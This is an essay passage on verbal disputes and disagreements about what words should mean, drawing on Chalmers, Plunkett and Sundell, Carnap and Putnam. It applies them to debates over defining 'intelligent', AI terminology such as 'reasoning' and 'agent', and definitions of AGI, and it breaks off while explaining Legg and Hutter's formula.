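Suppose Ana and Ben agree to stop using the words "intelligent", "clever" and "smart". Ana says that the program solves problems that people find very hard, and Ben agrees. Ben says that it can't play any other game, and Ana agrees. They both expect that engineers would have to start from scratch to build a program that plays draughts. They also agree about what the program is good for and would pay the same amount for it. They can't find anything to disagree about, so their dispute was wholly verbal.

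In another version of the story, the program learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Ana thinks its learning method would transfer to a new game, and Ben thinks it works only for chess. They can state this disagreement without the word "intelligent", but they might still be using "transfer" differently. Perhaps Ana would say the method had transferred even if engineers had to rewrite half of it first, and Ben would not.

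So they ban "transfer" as well. Ana now predicts that if engineers give the program the rules of draughts, change nothing else, and let it practise for a week, it will beat a trained human player. Ben predicts that it will lose. This disagreement is about the program, and they could settle it in a week.

The result might not end their original dispute, though. If the program wins at draughts and then at several other games, Ben may agree that it is intelligent in his sense. If it loses, Ana can still call it intelligent in hers. They would then agree about draughts but still have the verbal dispute from the first version. Their original dispute was therefore only partly verbal, and the test has helped them separate the verbal part from the factual part.

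### When the words run out

People can have a real disagreement even if they can't restate it without the disputed word. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If we ban that word, its speakers can't state any disagreement about anyone's height, but they may still have one.

English has far more words, but Chalmers thinks something similar can happen when people disagree about what is morally right. A Kantian might hold that an act is right if it follows a rule that everyone could adopt, and a consequentialist that it is right if it has the best results. If we ban "right", they can still disagree about which acts people ought to do. But "ought" expresses nearly the same moral idea, so we ban it too, and then "good", "wrong" and "should". They may then agree on everything they can still say about an act, including who did it, why, and what happened afterwards. Chalmers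 thinks they can still disagree about whether it was right.

He calls a concept bedrock if some real disagreements about it can't be restated in more basic terms. Consciousness is his other main example. Two people may agree about everything a mouse does and everything that happens in its brain, but disagree about whether it has experiences. They could ask instead whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but that rephrases the question without putting it in more basic terms. He also suggests that existence and some concepts from logic may be bedrock.

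The open-question argument in ethics helps explain why moral concepts may belong on this list. Suppose someone proposes that "right" just means "producing the most happiness". We can still ask whether it would be right to frame an innocent man if that produced the most happiness. A person who says no doesn't seem to have misunderstood an English word, the way someone who called a married man a bachelor would have. If the same is true of every definition in non-moral terms, no such definition could settle a moral dispute.

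Not everyone accepts this. On some subjectivist views, a person who calls an act right is only reporting a preference, so when two people agree on all the other facts, their moral dispute is verbal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that once we have settled what a creature can discriminate, report and do, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Other critics might deny that some concepts are more basic than others. They could still use the elimination test but would not expect it to end at any particular point.

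Chalmers admits he has no foolproof way to tell which concepts are bedrock. Repeated failure to restate a dispute in other words is some evidence that the concept is bedrock, but the parties may not have found the right words yet. He thinks people can only rarely claim that a concept is bedrock. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine, size and use but disagree about whether it is a car, nobody would believe they had reached something too basic to explain.

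"Intelligent" doesn't seem to be a bedrock word as Ana and Ben use it, since they can describe what the program does without it. But Ben might say that the program isn't intelligent because it doesn't understand chess, meaning that nothing in it is like a person's experience of seeing a threat. If Ana disagreed, they would be arguing about consciousness, and another week of draughts would not settle that argument.

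### Yudkowsky's taboo and Hirsch's translation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, recommended a similar technique in his blog post *Taboo Your Words* (2008). He took the name from a party game in which players must describe a word without saying it or certain related words. He advised two people who disagree about free will to say what they think people have or lack, instead of defining the phrase, and to do so without using it or related words such as "choose".

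Yudkowsky also warned against inventing a new word to stand in for the banned one, because people would carry on as before under a new label. They can't easily do that with numbered terms if each one abbreviates a description they have already written down. The bigger difference is that Chalmers allows for bedrock concepts, which people can't describe in other words. Someone who assumed there were none would conclude too quickly that the Kantian and the consequentialist have nothing to argue about.

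The philosopher Eli Hirsch proposed a translation test instead. In Chalmers's paraphrase, we imagine each party living in a community where everyone talks as that party does. The dispute is verbal if, on the correct interpretation of both languages, each party would agree that the other speaks the truth in their own language. Hirsch thinks the correct interpretation is charitable, in that it avoids attributing certain kinds of error to speakers.

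In Ana's community, everyone calls the chess program intelligent while knowing that it can't play draughts. A charitable visitor would translate their word "intelligent" as "able to solve very hard problems" rather than suppose that the whole community was wrong about chess programs. Ben could then agree that what they say is true. The test also works for Guido, since in a community that talked as he does, "billion" would mean a million million.

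Chalmers thinks that the test misses some verbal disputes. Suppose two people agree that Sue said something false that she believed, but one of them says she lied because he thinks, without much reflection, that any false statement is a lie. He would change his mind after considering a few cases. He may have had the ordinary concept of lying from the start, so imagining a community of people like him need not change what he means. The test then implies that the dispute is not verbal, though it seems to be.

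Charitable interpretation is less reliable for bedrock concepts. Suppose one community says flies are conscious and another says only humans are, although both know everything scientists have discovered about flies. A charitable interpreter would conclude that they mean different things by "conscious". But they may mean the same thing, and one community may be wrong. The same could be true of two communities that know the same facts about farming but disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals.

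### What critics say the test gets wrong

Cohnitz has the opposite worry, that the idea of bedrock makes it too easy to treat fundamental disputes as real. He uses an example that Chalmers gave elsewhere. Humans looking at two apples on a table say that there are two objects there, while Martians say that there are three, because they also count the pair as an object. They could introduce separate terms and agree that there are two human-objects and three Martian-objects. But they might still disagree about whether the third object really exists.

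If the parties to a dispute about existence can't restate it in other terms, it looks like a bedrock dispute. Cohnitz thinks that they may instead have different basic concepts of existence, and that neither side can acquire the other's. They would then be talking past each other, but no new vocabulary would help them see how. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. A merely verbal dispute comes from a shallow one, which the parties can resolve by distinguishing senses that they all understand.

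Chalmers thinks that people with very different opinions can share a bedrock concept, so the Martian's strange beliefs about existence wouldn't show that his concept of it is strange. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the Martian and the human share a concept. When people have no other words for restating their dispute, they can't use the elimination test to find out whether they really disagree or have concepts that don't match. Cohnitz accepts that they can't use his definitions to find out either, and that they would need independent evidence.

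In her doctoral thesis, *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates* (2025), Elisabetta Sassarini doubts that even the standard examples of verbal disputes are only about words. A fisherman and a biologist agree that whales live in water and have backbones, lungs and warm blood, but disagree about whether whales are fish. Most philosophers who write about verbal disputes would say the two disagree about the word "fish". Sassarini suggests that they may disagree about whether to be a fish is to be an aquatic vertebrate. People who had never heard the word "fish" could disagree about this, so it isn't a question about English. They would answer it by consulting biology, not a dictionary. For example, they might ask whether common ancestry matters more to classification than the ability to interbreed.

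Chalmers had anticipated a reply of this kind. Let "fish-1" mean any aquatic vertebrate and "fish-2" mean a cold-blooded one with gills. The fisherman and the biologist agree that whales are fish-1 and not fish-2. Chalmers can't see what would be left to care about in asking which of these is really fish, apart from how people use or ought to use the word. A prize might depend on the answer, but the judges could award it by settling what the word means. He contrasts this with a dispute about the exact position of a particle. That dispute would normally be pointless too, but if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on the particle, we couldn't work out where the asteroid would land by deciding what words mean. In the book chapter that revises his article, he adds that anyone who refuses to call such disputes verbal may call them "schmerbal" instead, since nothing substantive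 depends on the label.

Sassarini answers the charge that the fisherman and the biologist already agree about everything. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, the first as seen in the evening and the second as seen in the morning. On some theories of belief, anyone who believes that Hesperus is bright also believes that Phosphorus is bright, even if they would deny it in those words. On these theories, people can agree on every relevant proposition and still have a legitimate dispute about whether Hesperus is Phosphorus. So complete agreement doesn't show that a dispute is defective.

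The comparison is helpful, but the cases differ. An astronomer who learned that Hesperus is Phosphorus could use evening observations to predict what would appear in the morning, whereas the fisherman and the biologist already make the same predictions about whales. If they disagree about whether grouping whales with cows explains more about whale anatomy than grouping them with sharks, they can say so without using the word "fish", so the elimination test would reveal the disagreement. Much of the biology Sassarini has in mind may be like this. But the test can't show that she is wrong about whatever is left, because the people using the test have to decide for themselves whether what is left matters.

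Balcerak Jackson thinks a dispute is verbal when there is no single question that both parties are trying to answer. In an example that Sassarini discusses, a stranger asks Kermit and Gonzo where to buy books on metaphysics. Gonzo guesses that the stranger means the study of past lives and out-of-body experiences, as some Americans do, and recommends a shop. Kermit assumes the stranger means philosophy and says the shop has no books on metaphysics. They agree about what the shop sells and may themselves use the word in the same way. Sassarini replies that they still disagree about what the word meant when the stranger used it, so Chalmers's account can cover the case. That seems right, but it is still useful to ask people what question they think they are answering, particularly when a third person asked it.

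In *Words Matter*, Inga Vermeulen (2013) also finds shortcomings in the elimination test, and she recommends an updated version of Carnap's explication. She thinks the ordinary meanings of words matter less than how people should revise them to suit their aims. Ana and Ben might well need to revise the meaning of "intelligent" after the first version of the test. They would know that they don't disagree about the program, but to write a report together, they would still have to decide what the word should mean in it.

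According to Sassarini, Vermeulen's later work describes verbal disputes in terms of what speakers intend to convey. Suppose someone says that there is a hippopotamus in the fridge, intending to convey that there is an orange there, and a friend denies it. Each thinks the other rejects what they intended to convey, but neither does. Sassarini objects that if the community helps to fix what people think, it may also help to fix what they intend to convey, which brings back the difficulty about Guido. In practice, the friends could open the fridge and would find that they disagreed only about what to call the orange.

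### How often people differ without noticing

A test for verbal disputes is of little use unless people fairly often mean different things by the same word and sometimes fail to notice. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much people's concepts vary and whether people are aware of the variation.

The researchers recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half answered questions about ten animals and half about ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and said which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to it. They judged all 36 pairs of the remaining nine animals or politicians twice. Each time, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

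People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they were not choosing at random. But by the researchers' measure, two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical comparison. The researchers then used a statistical model to group people with similar answers. The model allows for people's inconsistency and uses more groups only when the answers justify them. It produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two people belonged to the same group ranged from roughly 14% to 70% across the animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

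To estimate how many groups the whole population might contain, the researchers borrowed a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. They estimated between 6 and 50 groups for each word.

They also found that people were bad at guessing how many others shared their view. On most questions, people thought about two thirds of others would agree with them, whatever the true figure was. Even people whose answer almost nobody else gave typically believed they were in the majority. People guessed higher only on questions where nearly everyone agreed.

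In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or politician. The model again found several groups for each word, 6 to 11 for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues conclude that people often attach different concepts to the same word without knowing it, and that this may help explain why they talk past each other about politics. The study gives good evidence that people's judgments differ in stable ways and that people underestimate how much, but weaker evidence that they mean different things by the same word. Two birdwatchers may call exactly the same birds finches but disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, perhaps because one is thinking about size and the other about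 where the animals live.

People who disagree about whether Donald Trump is interesting are nearly always talking about the same man. On Mill's view that a proper name only denotes, they mean the same thing by his name and have different opinions about him. The researchers note that on some theories of concepts, the features people associate with Trump help to determine what they mean by "Trump". But then almost any difference of opinion can count as a difference of meaning, which was also the problem with Locke's treatment of bats. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have disagreed about the seals because they had different ideas of what "graceful" means.

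The people in the study also didn't argue with each other, so its numbers don't estimate how many disputes are verbal. Two people could have quite different concepts of a finch without ever disagreeing about one. They could also share a concept of intelligence but disagree about whether any given program is intelligent. To find out how often disputes are verbal, researchers would have to start with pairs of people who disagree and see how many pairs could still disagree without using the disputed word.

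## Disputes about what a word ought to mean

If Ana and Ben have to award a prize for the first intelligent machine, they may keep arguing even after finding that they agree about everything the chess program can do. Each knows exactly what the other means by "intelligent", but they still have to decide whether the program wins.

Merely verbal disputes end once people see that they mean different things by a word. Disputes about what the word should mean can continue, and Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, uses this persistence to distinguish the two. In her example, one person says that Buffalo, a city in western New York, is in the American Midwest. Another objects that the government's Midwest region excludes New York. The first person doesn't care, because they think Buffalo's industrial history and dialect make it Midwestern. Neither needs to be missing any fact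 about Buffalo. But Americans associate the Midwest with a simple and virtuous way of life, so someone from Buffalo may care a lot about the label.

### Persuasive definitions

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson explained in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938) why people fight over some words more than others. He thought a word like "culture" has a descriptive meaning, which determines what it applies to, and an emotive meaning, which is the approval it conveys. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but keeps the emotive meaning, so that people come to approve of something new.

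*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, retells his example of two people discussing a friend. One points out that the friend has little education and makes few literary references, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other replies that he has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and so has far deeper culture than many people with better schooling. "Culture" is vague enough to allow this second use. The second speaker hopes that the first, who respects cultured people, will now respect their friend.

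ICAR objects that Stevenson treats only the second speaker as a persuader, when the first has also chosen one definition of a vague word and uses it to exclude the friend from a group people admire. The first speaker's definition looks like the plain truth only because it is traditional. This seems right, so people who defend the established sense of a word can't assume that only their opponents have a motive.

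ICAR also describes persuasive definitions as ad hoc, meaning that people make them to fit a case they already have in mind. That suggests a way to check for them. If a company defines "intelligent" by tests that its own program has just passed, we can ask whether it would call a rival's program intelligent for passing the same tests.

### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some of these disputes never end, and that this need not be anyone's fault. He imagined a championship in which nobody keeps score. Each team has its own style of play, the champions are whichever team plays the game best, and each team's supporters keep trying to win over everyone else. Gallie thought that people argue about art, democracy and social justice in much the same way. He gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

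1. People use it to praise some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts differently.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends its use against theirs.
6. All sides trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept.
7. Their competition plausibly helps to preserve or develop what was good in that example.

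Gallie added the last two conditions to distinguish these concepts from confused ones. If people who argue about "democracy" had no shared example, they might be using one word for two things. For Gallie, the shared example was a long tradition of demands and revolts against inequality.

"Intelligence" meets the first five conditions fairly well. It is a term of praise, and Ana gives more weight to the difficulty of the problems a program solves, while Ben gives more to their variety. The shared example might be human thought. It is harder to say whether the last condition holds, though rival tests of intelligence may well lead engineers to build more versatile programs. Gallie gives no sure way to tell a dispute that will never end from one that nobody has settled yet, so it would be premature to stop looking for a better definition just because people have argued for a long time.

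### Arguing about a word by using it

People seldom say they are arguing about how to use a word. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for a dispute in which people argue for a way of using a word simply by using it that way.

Plunkett and Sundell take an example from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard a debate on sports radio about whether a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century should include the racehorse Secretariat. Both sides knew how fast he was and which races he had won, but only one side was willing to call an animal an athlete. According to Plunkett and Sundell, each side said something true in its own sense of "athlete", and the two sides disagreed about which sense to use when deciding whom to honour.

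Two people can disagree even when what each of them says is literally true. Plunkett and Sundell give a simpler example. One person says that there is one proton in a helium nucleus, and another says, "No, there are two." On a common theory of number words, "there is one" literally means that there is at least one, so both sentences are true. But the first speaker also conveys that there is exactly one, which is false. Similarly, someone who says "Secretariat is an athlete" conveys that we ought to use "athlete" in a way that includes him, and someone else can reject that.

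Disputes about what a word ought to mean can be worth having. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering in order to punish someone or get information. The US Justice Department once counted pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain that accompanies death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. People who use different definitions can agree about what happens when interrogators waterboard a prisoner, but the choice of definition may affect whether interrogators are allowed to do it.

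Many people in such disputes would deny that they are arguing about a word. The philosopher Herman Cappelen objects that they care about torture rather than the word "torture", and wouldn't expect a ruling on the word to settle anything. Plunkett and Sundell (2022), in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, reply that the disagreement people immediately express may not be the one they care about most. Their earlier paper describes a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car together. The couple are arguing about the merits of Subarus, but they really want to settle what to buy. The people on the radio may likewise care most about whether horses deserve that kind of praise.

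People can be mistaken about what they are arguing about. Cohnitz describes a couple who start arguing about whether to go to a football match or the theatre on Saturday. One thinks they are still discussing Saturday, while the other has moved on to how their partner makes plans in general, so giving way about the theatre won't end the argument.

Plunkett and Sundell concede in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* (2021) that speakers may strongly resist their analysis, but they had already argued in 2013 that ordinary speakers have many mistaken intuitions about language. This doesn't fully answer the objection. Each side on the radio presumably thought the other meant the same thing by "athlete" and was wrong about Secretariat. If Plunkett and Sundell are right, each side misunderstood the other. Someone who favours charitable interpretation, as Hirsch does, should be reluctant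 to attribute so much misunderstanding to fluent speakers. Plunkett and Sundell rely mainly on the fact that the two sides apply the word differently even when they know all the relevant facts, and they accept that this is only initial evidence of a difference in meaning.

Other critics doubt how much the idea explains. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people can mean the same thing by "torture" and disagree about whether it is ever justified, and two editors can negotiate whether "midday" in a timetable covers half past twelve without disagreeing about values.

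Sometimes people disagree about whether their dispute is about facts or about words. Rudolph discusses the 1619 Project, a collection in the *New York Times Magazine* about slavery's place in American history. Its introductory essay said that one of the primary reasons the colonists declared independence was to protect slavery. A group of historians called this a factual error, while the project's defenders called it a matter of interpretation. Both sides might agree about what each colonist believed but disagree about how many colonists must share a motive before it counts as one of "the colonists'" primary reasons. Rudolph thinks most disputes of this sort involve a metalinguistic negotiation. But she holds that we can't tell from a sentence alone whether it states a fact or an interpretation, because that depends on what the speakers already take for granted.

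### Explication and changing the subject

People who argue about what a word should mean need a way to compare proposals, and Carnap's four requirements for an explication provide one. He illustrated them with the word "warm", which scientists replaced with "temperature". The new concept is similar to the old one, since things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. It is more exact, because a thermometer gives a number. It is also much more fruitful, meaning that it appears in many general laws, such as those relating the temperature of a gas to its pressure. The fourth requirement, simplicity, matters only when proposals meet the other three equally well.

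Carnap also wanted people to first say which sense of a word they are replacing. Someone explicating "salt", for instance, should say whether they mean what people put on food or the much larger class of compounds that chemists call salts.

Strawson compared explication to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. The textbook may be excellent, but it is about something else. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes, but that a specialised tool works better for some of them. This is a good defence of explication in science, but it is less convincing as a reply to Strawson's example, because the person who sighed wasn't asking for a more precise concept of the heart.

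In *Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson had already suggested a way to tell these cases apart. He calls a new definition "relevant" if people who understand it can use the word in the new sense to say everything they then want to say, and never need the old, unclear sense. By this standard, whether an explication changes the subject depends partly on who is asking. A count of board games might replace "intelligent" for an engineer ranking programs, but not for a parent worried about a child.

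### Whether anyone can change what a word means

Philosophers now often call the work of assessing and improving concepts "conceptual engineering". Sally Haslanger gave an influential example in *Gender and Race* (2000). She asked what purposes the concept of a woman should serve, rather than what people ordinarily mean by "woman", and chose understanding and fighting injustice. She proposed, roughly, that a woman is someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female role in reproduction.

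Critics point out that under Haslanger's definition, a queen whom nobody subordinates would not be a woman, which sounds like a change of subject. Haslanger answers that we can justify revising a word's meaning if the word keeps its central function, for example by helping to explain what people already used it to describe. She wrote that the world by itself can't tell us what gender or race is, and that it is up to us to decide. But she didn't think every revision was acceptable. Whether people should adopt one also depends on their goals and on the effects of the new usage.

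Cappelen is much more doubtful about our power to decide what words mean. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he argues that a word's meaning depends on its history, on experts, and on the behaviour of a great many speakers, in ways that nobody fully understands or controls. He still thinks people should try to improve their concepts, though they can't count on succeeding. He also replies to Strawson that people can stay on the same topic even if a word's meaning changes somewhat. For example, when a country first allows same-sex couples to marry, newspaper articles from before and after the change are still about marriage.

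Pluto shows how little control even a respected authority has over what a word means. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that requires a body to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Pluto hasn't done. Rudolph imagines someone who knows all this and replies, "I don't accept the IAU's definition! Pluto is a planet." This person isn't mistaken about Pluto or about what the astronomers decided.

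Cappelen's doubts don't affect a definition that Ana uses only in her own article, but they apply once other people start repeating her conclusions.

### Gold and intelligence

The rest of the argument depends on whether a word's meaning comes from how people describe a thing or from the thing itself. In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast suggests it can come from both. He distinguishes a "core" meaning, which speakers share because they need to coordinate their behaviour, from a second meaning, which he explains using Hilary Putnam's ideas.

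Locke thought that a thing deserves the name "gold" if it fits the speaker's idea of gold. Saul Kripke, in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*, and Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), argued instead that people use "gold" for whatever has the same inner nature as the samples they call gold, even if they don't know what that nature is. After Locke's time, chemists found that gold atoms have 79 protons. Iron pyrites fooled many prospectors because it is yellow and shiny, but it was never gold. Putnam added that Archimedes could have called some other metal gold because he couldn't tell the difference, and that he would have been wrong.

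People can even be wrong about the qualities they use to identify a thing. Kripke imagined that we discovered gold was blue and had looked yellow only because of an optical illusion near gold mines. He thought we would say that gold had turned out to be blue, rather than that there was no gold. Most of us also can't tell real gold from a good imitation, so we rely on experts who can. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

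If "intelligent" works like "gold", a stipulated definition can miss what the word ordinarily refers to. Defining "gold" as "shiny yellow mineral" would group gold with pyrite. When Ana defines "intelligent" as "able to beat a grandmaster at chess", she may likewise group intelligent programs with programs that are not intelligent in the ordinary sense. That would not make her claims false in her own sense, but a reader who wanted to know whether the programs were intelligent would still not know.

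There is some reason to think that "intelligent" works this way. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to tiny movements that his questioners made without realising it. People didn't count this as another way of being good at arithmetic. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations. Many people deny that such a machine would be intelligent, however well it talked. In both cases, people seem to care about what produces the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which may be a sign of a common cause.

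But the samples that people call intelligent may have no single inner nature in common. Putnam noted that people use "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look much alike. If different abilities make people, crows and computer programs good at solving problems, "intelligent" may be more like "jade" than "gold". The pattern in test scores doesn't settle this. Several separate abilities could produce it if each test uses many of them, and a common cause in people might not exist in machines. "Intelligent" might also be like "clock". A sundial and a wristwatch have almost nothing in common inside, but both are clocks because of what they do.

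Even if intelligence is a natural kind like gold, we would still have to say what counts as having the same inner nature. No computer program is intelligent if this means having the same sort of brain cells, but some may be if handling information in a similar way is enough. Putnam thought that which similarities matter depends partly on our interests. So the comparison with gold is a good reason not to assume that a convenient definition has captured what people were asking about, but it doesn't settle which machines are intelligent.

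### How free we are to draw categories

Writers on rationality have had a similar argument about categories in general. In *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008), Yudkowsky considered someone who lists salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout as "fish", and who could insist that a list can't be wrong. He answered that dolphins don't belong on it, because the point of the word is to group things that are alike. He thought that anyone who wants to define "art" should similarly find out which things really resemble one another, instead of treating the choice as arbitrary.

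The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took a more permissive view in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014). He imagined someone telling King Solomon that whales are not fish. Solomon's Hebrew word *dag* covers both, which suits him because the officials in charge of *dag* have boats and those in charge of land animals do not. Alexander accepted that there are facts about whether whales have lungs or fins, but he thought there was no further fact about whether Solomon had put them in the right category. He compared categories to national borders, which people can judge by how well they serve some purpose but not as true or false.

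Zack Davis replied in *The Categories Were Made for Man to Make Predictions* (2018) and *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that we use categories to infer what we haven't observed from what we have. Suppose Solomon's boats bring in one whale for every nine fish. A cook who hears only that a *dag* is coming can be 90% sure that it has gills. If she hears that a fish is coming, in the modern sense, she can be certain. So she learns more about the animal's body from the modern word, and this doesn't depend on what anyone would like to be true.

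The example also supports part of Alexander's case. A boatbuilder who hears that the king wants more *dag* knows that somebody will need a boat, whether the animals are whales or fish. Davis can accept this, because the best category for prediction depends on what a person wants to predict. A company that wants to know which programs can write dangerous software needs a different category from a school that wants to know which can explain algebra.

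The two disagree more deeply about choosing categories for reasons unrelated to prediction. Alexander's main example was gender. He argued that people should classify transgender people as they ask, because it spares them distress and burdens others little. Davis objects that if people choose a category because they like the effects of using it, the word becomes a worse guide to what things are like. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends partly on values, so a theory of categories can't settle it alone.

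Their arguments agree more closely that it is a mistake to use a category to make predictions it wasn't designed to support. Suppose a fund counts a program as "intelligent" so that the program's makers can receive a grant. That may be a good reason for the fund to use the label. But an insurer who later sees the label and infers that the program will cope with unfamiliar situations is making this mistake.

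### Technical words with everyday associations

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that researchers and companies benefit from this kind of mistake (a polysemous word has several related senses). They coin "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while remaining able to fall back on the technical one if someone objects.

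One of their examples is "reasoning". Wei and colleagues described "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. They left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but their paper's title says the technique elicits reasoning. Another example is "agent". In its minimal technical sense, an agent is a program that maps inputs to outputs, perhaps repeatedly and with a signal that rewards good results. But Google tells its customers that AI agents pursue goals, show reasoning and planning, and have some autonomy to make decisions.

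Authors who slip from a stipulated sense into the ordinary one, as Swartz describes, fool themselves. In the cases LaCroix and colleagues have in mind, the audience makes the slip and the speaker gains from it. They don't require that the speaker intend this, only that the speaker could foresee the misunderstanding and that journals, investors and newspapers reward the more exciting word. The result resembles a persuasive definition, because the technical sense changes what a program must do to count as "reasoning" but people still admire the program for reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues also contrast it with explication. Strawson complained that Carnap replaced one meaning with another, whereas someone who glosslights uses both at once.

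An obvious defence is that every science borrows ordinary words. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no "work" on it, and nobody objects to that usage. LaCroix and colleagues accept much of this, agreeing that sciences normally start with inexact everyday terms and sharpen them, and that "agent" has a legitimate technical history. They even give an example in which borrowing helped. Psychologists' research on how animals learn from rewards influenced a family of computer algorithms, which later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do.

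They answer that the audience has changed. They say that until the 1990s, such language circulated mostly among experts who knew its limits, but now customers, journalists and lawmakers use it too. They compare such language to Darwin's term "fitness", whose everyday associations influenced how the public received his ideas, with terrible social consequences. They also think scare quotes and footnotes don't excuse an author who knows how most people will understand a word.

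This answer shows that borrowing can do harm, but not that every term on their list does. To show that a particular word misleads people, we would need to know that they take it in its everyday sense and that it is false of the systems in that sense. As evidence that people take the words in their everyday sense, LaCroix and colleagues rely largely on headlines, such as "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?" The writer of that headline might think that programs are morally responsible, but might just as well be asking which company should pay. LaCroix and colleagues also cite a study by Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, but this finding doesn't show whether words like "agent" are the reason.

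For the second, they often assume what their opponents deny. They argue that an "agentic" system only appears to show initiative because it is a loop that keeps calling a language model and running other programs. But a description of how a system works doesn't by itself show that it lacks initiative, just as a description of neurons doesn't show that a person lacks it. Someone has to say what initiative requires and then find out whether the system has it. If "reasoning" is more like "clock" than "gold", the word, in its ordinary sense, might accurately describe what some programs do.

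Their case is better for "hallucination", since the ordinary word implies that something has gone wrong with perception, and a language model that invents a reference hasn't misperceived one. The word may suggest that such errors are occasional lapses in a system that otherwise keeps track of the truth, even though few readers probably believe that chatbots see things. LaCroix and colleagues found an earlier use that gave the opposite impression. In 1982, researchers in text processing used "hallucinations" for complete misreadings that a program produced without any sign of error, and said that producing nothing would probably be better.

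In the 1970s, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to use a meaningless name like "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. Readers can test an advertisement for a "reasoning" model in the same way, by replacing "reasoning" with "step-writing". If nothing in the advertisement is impressive after the change, it was relying on the word, but a claim that the model solves problems other models can't would be as impressive as before.

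## Competing definitions of intelligence and AGI

Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking whether machines can think. He called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about a game. Researchers have since defined intelligence, and more recently AGI, in many other ways. Their definitions measure such different things that one system can meet some and fail others. These differences caused problems in September 2026, when two executives said that AGI had arrived.

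### Turing's game

Turing's interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to fool the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether interrogators would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most people know, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

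Turing thought it absurd to try to find out whether machines can think by studying how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", because that would amount to an opinion poll. He openly replaced the vague question with a more exact one, based on his imitation game. This was closer to what Carnap later called explication.

Turing also saw that the two questions could have different answers. A machine might do something that we ought to call thinking, yet lose the game because its thinking is so unlike ours. So he didn't treat losing as proof that a machine can't think, and he replied that this possibility needn't trouble us if somebody builds a machine that wins.

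It is harder to say what winning Turing's imitation game proves. Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in an enormous table, would win, but people who deny that it thinks may understand the game well. Turing answered a similar objection by saying that we can't check directly whether other people think either. We assume they do, and he suggested treating machines the same way. This is a good reason to take a win as evidence of thinking, but if a win is only evidence, thinking must be something other than winning.

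Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test, the imitation game. Whether that change matters depends on why someone asked the original question. The game is good enough for a company that wants a machine to answer customers' letters, but someone who wants to know whether the machine has experiences still won't know after it wins.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This prediction could come true because machines improved or because the meaning of "think" changed.

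### A formula for intelligence

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. They were unimpressed by definitions such as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which only leave us with another phrase to define. Their own summary was that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

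Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- **π** is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions on the basis of what has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- **V(μ,π)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
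- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the final score. Each extra bit of program halves it.
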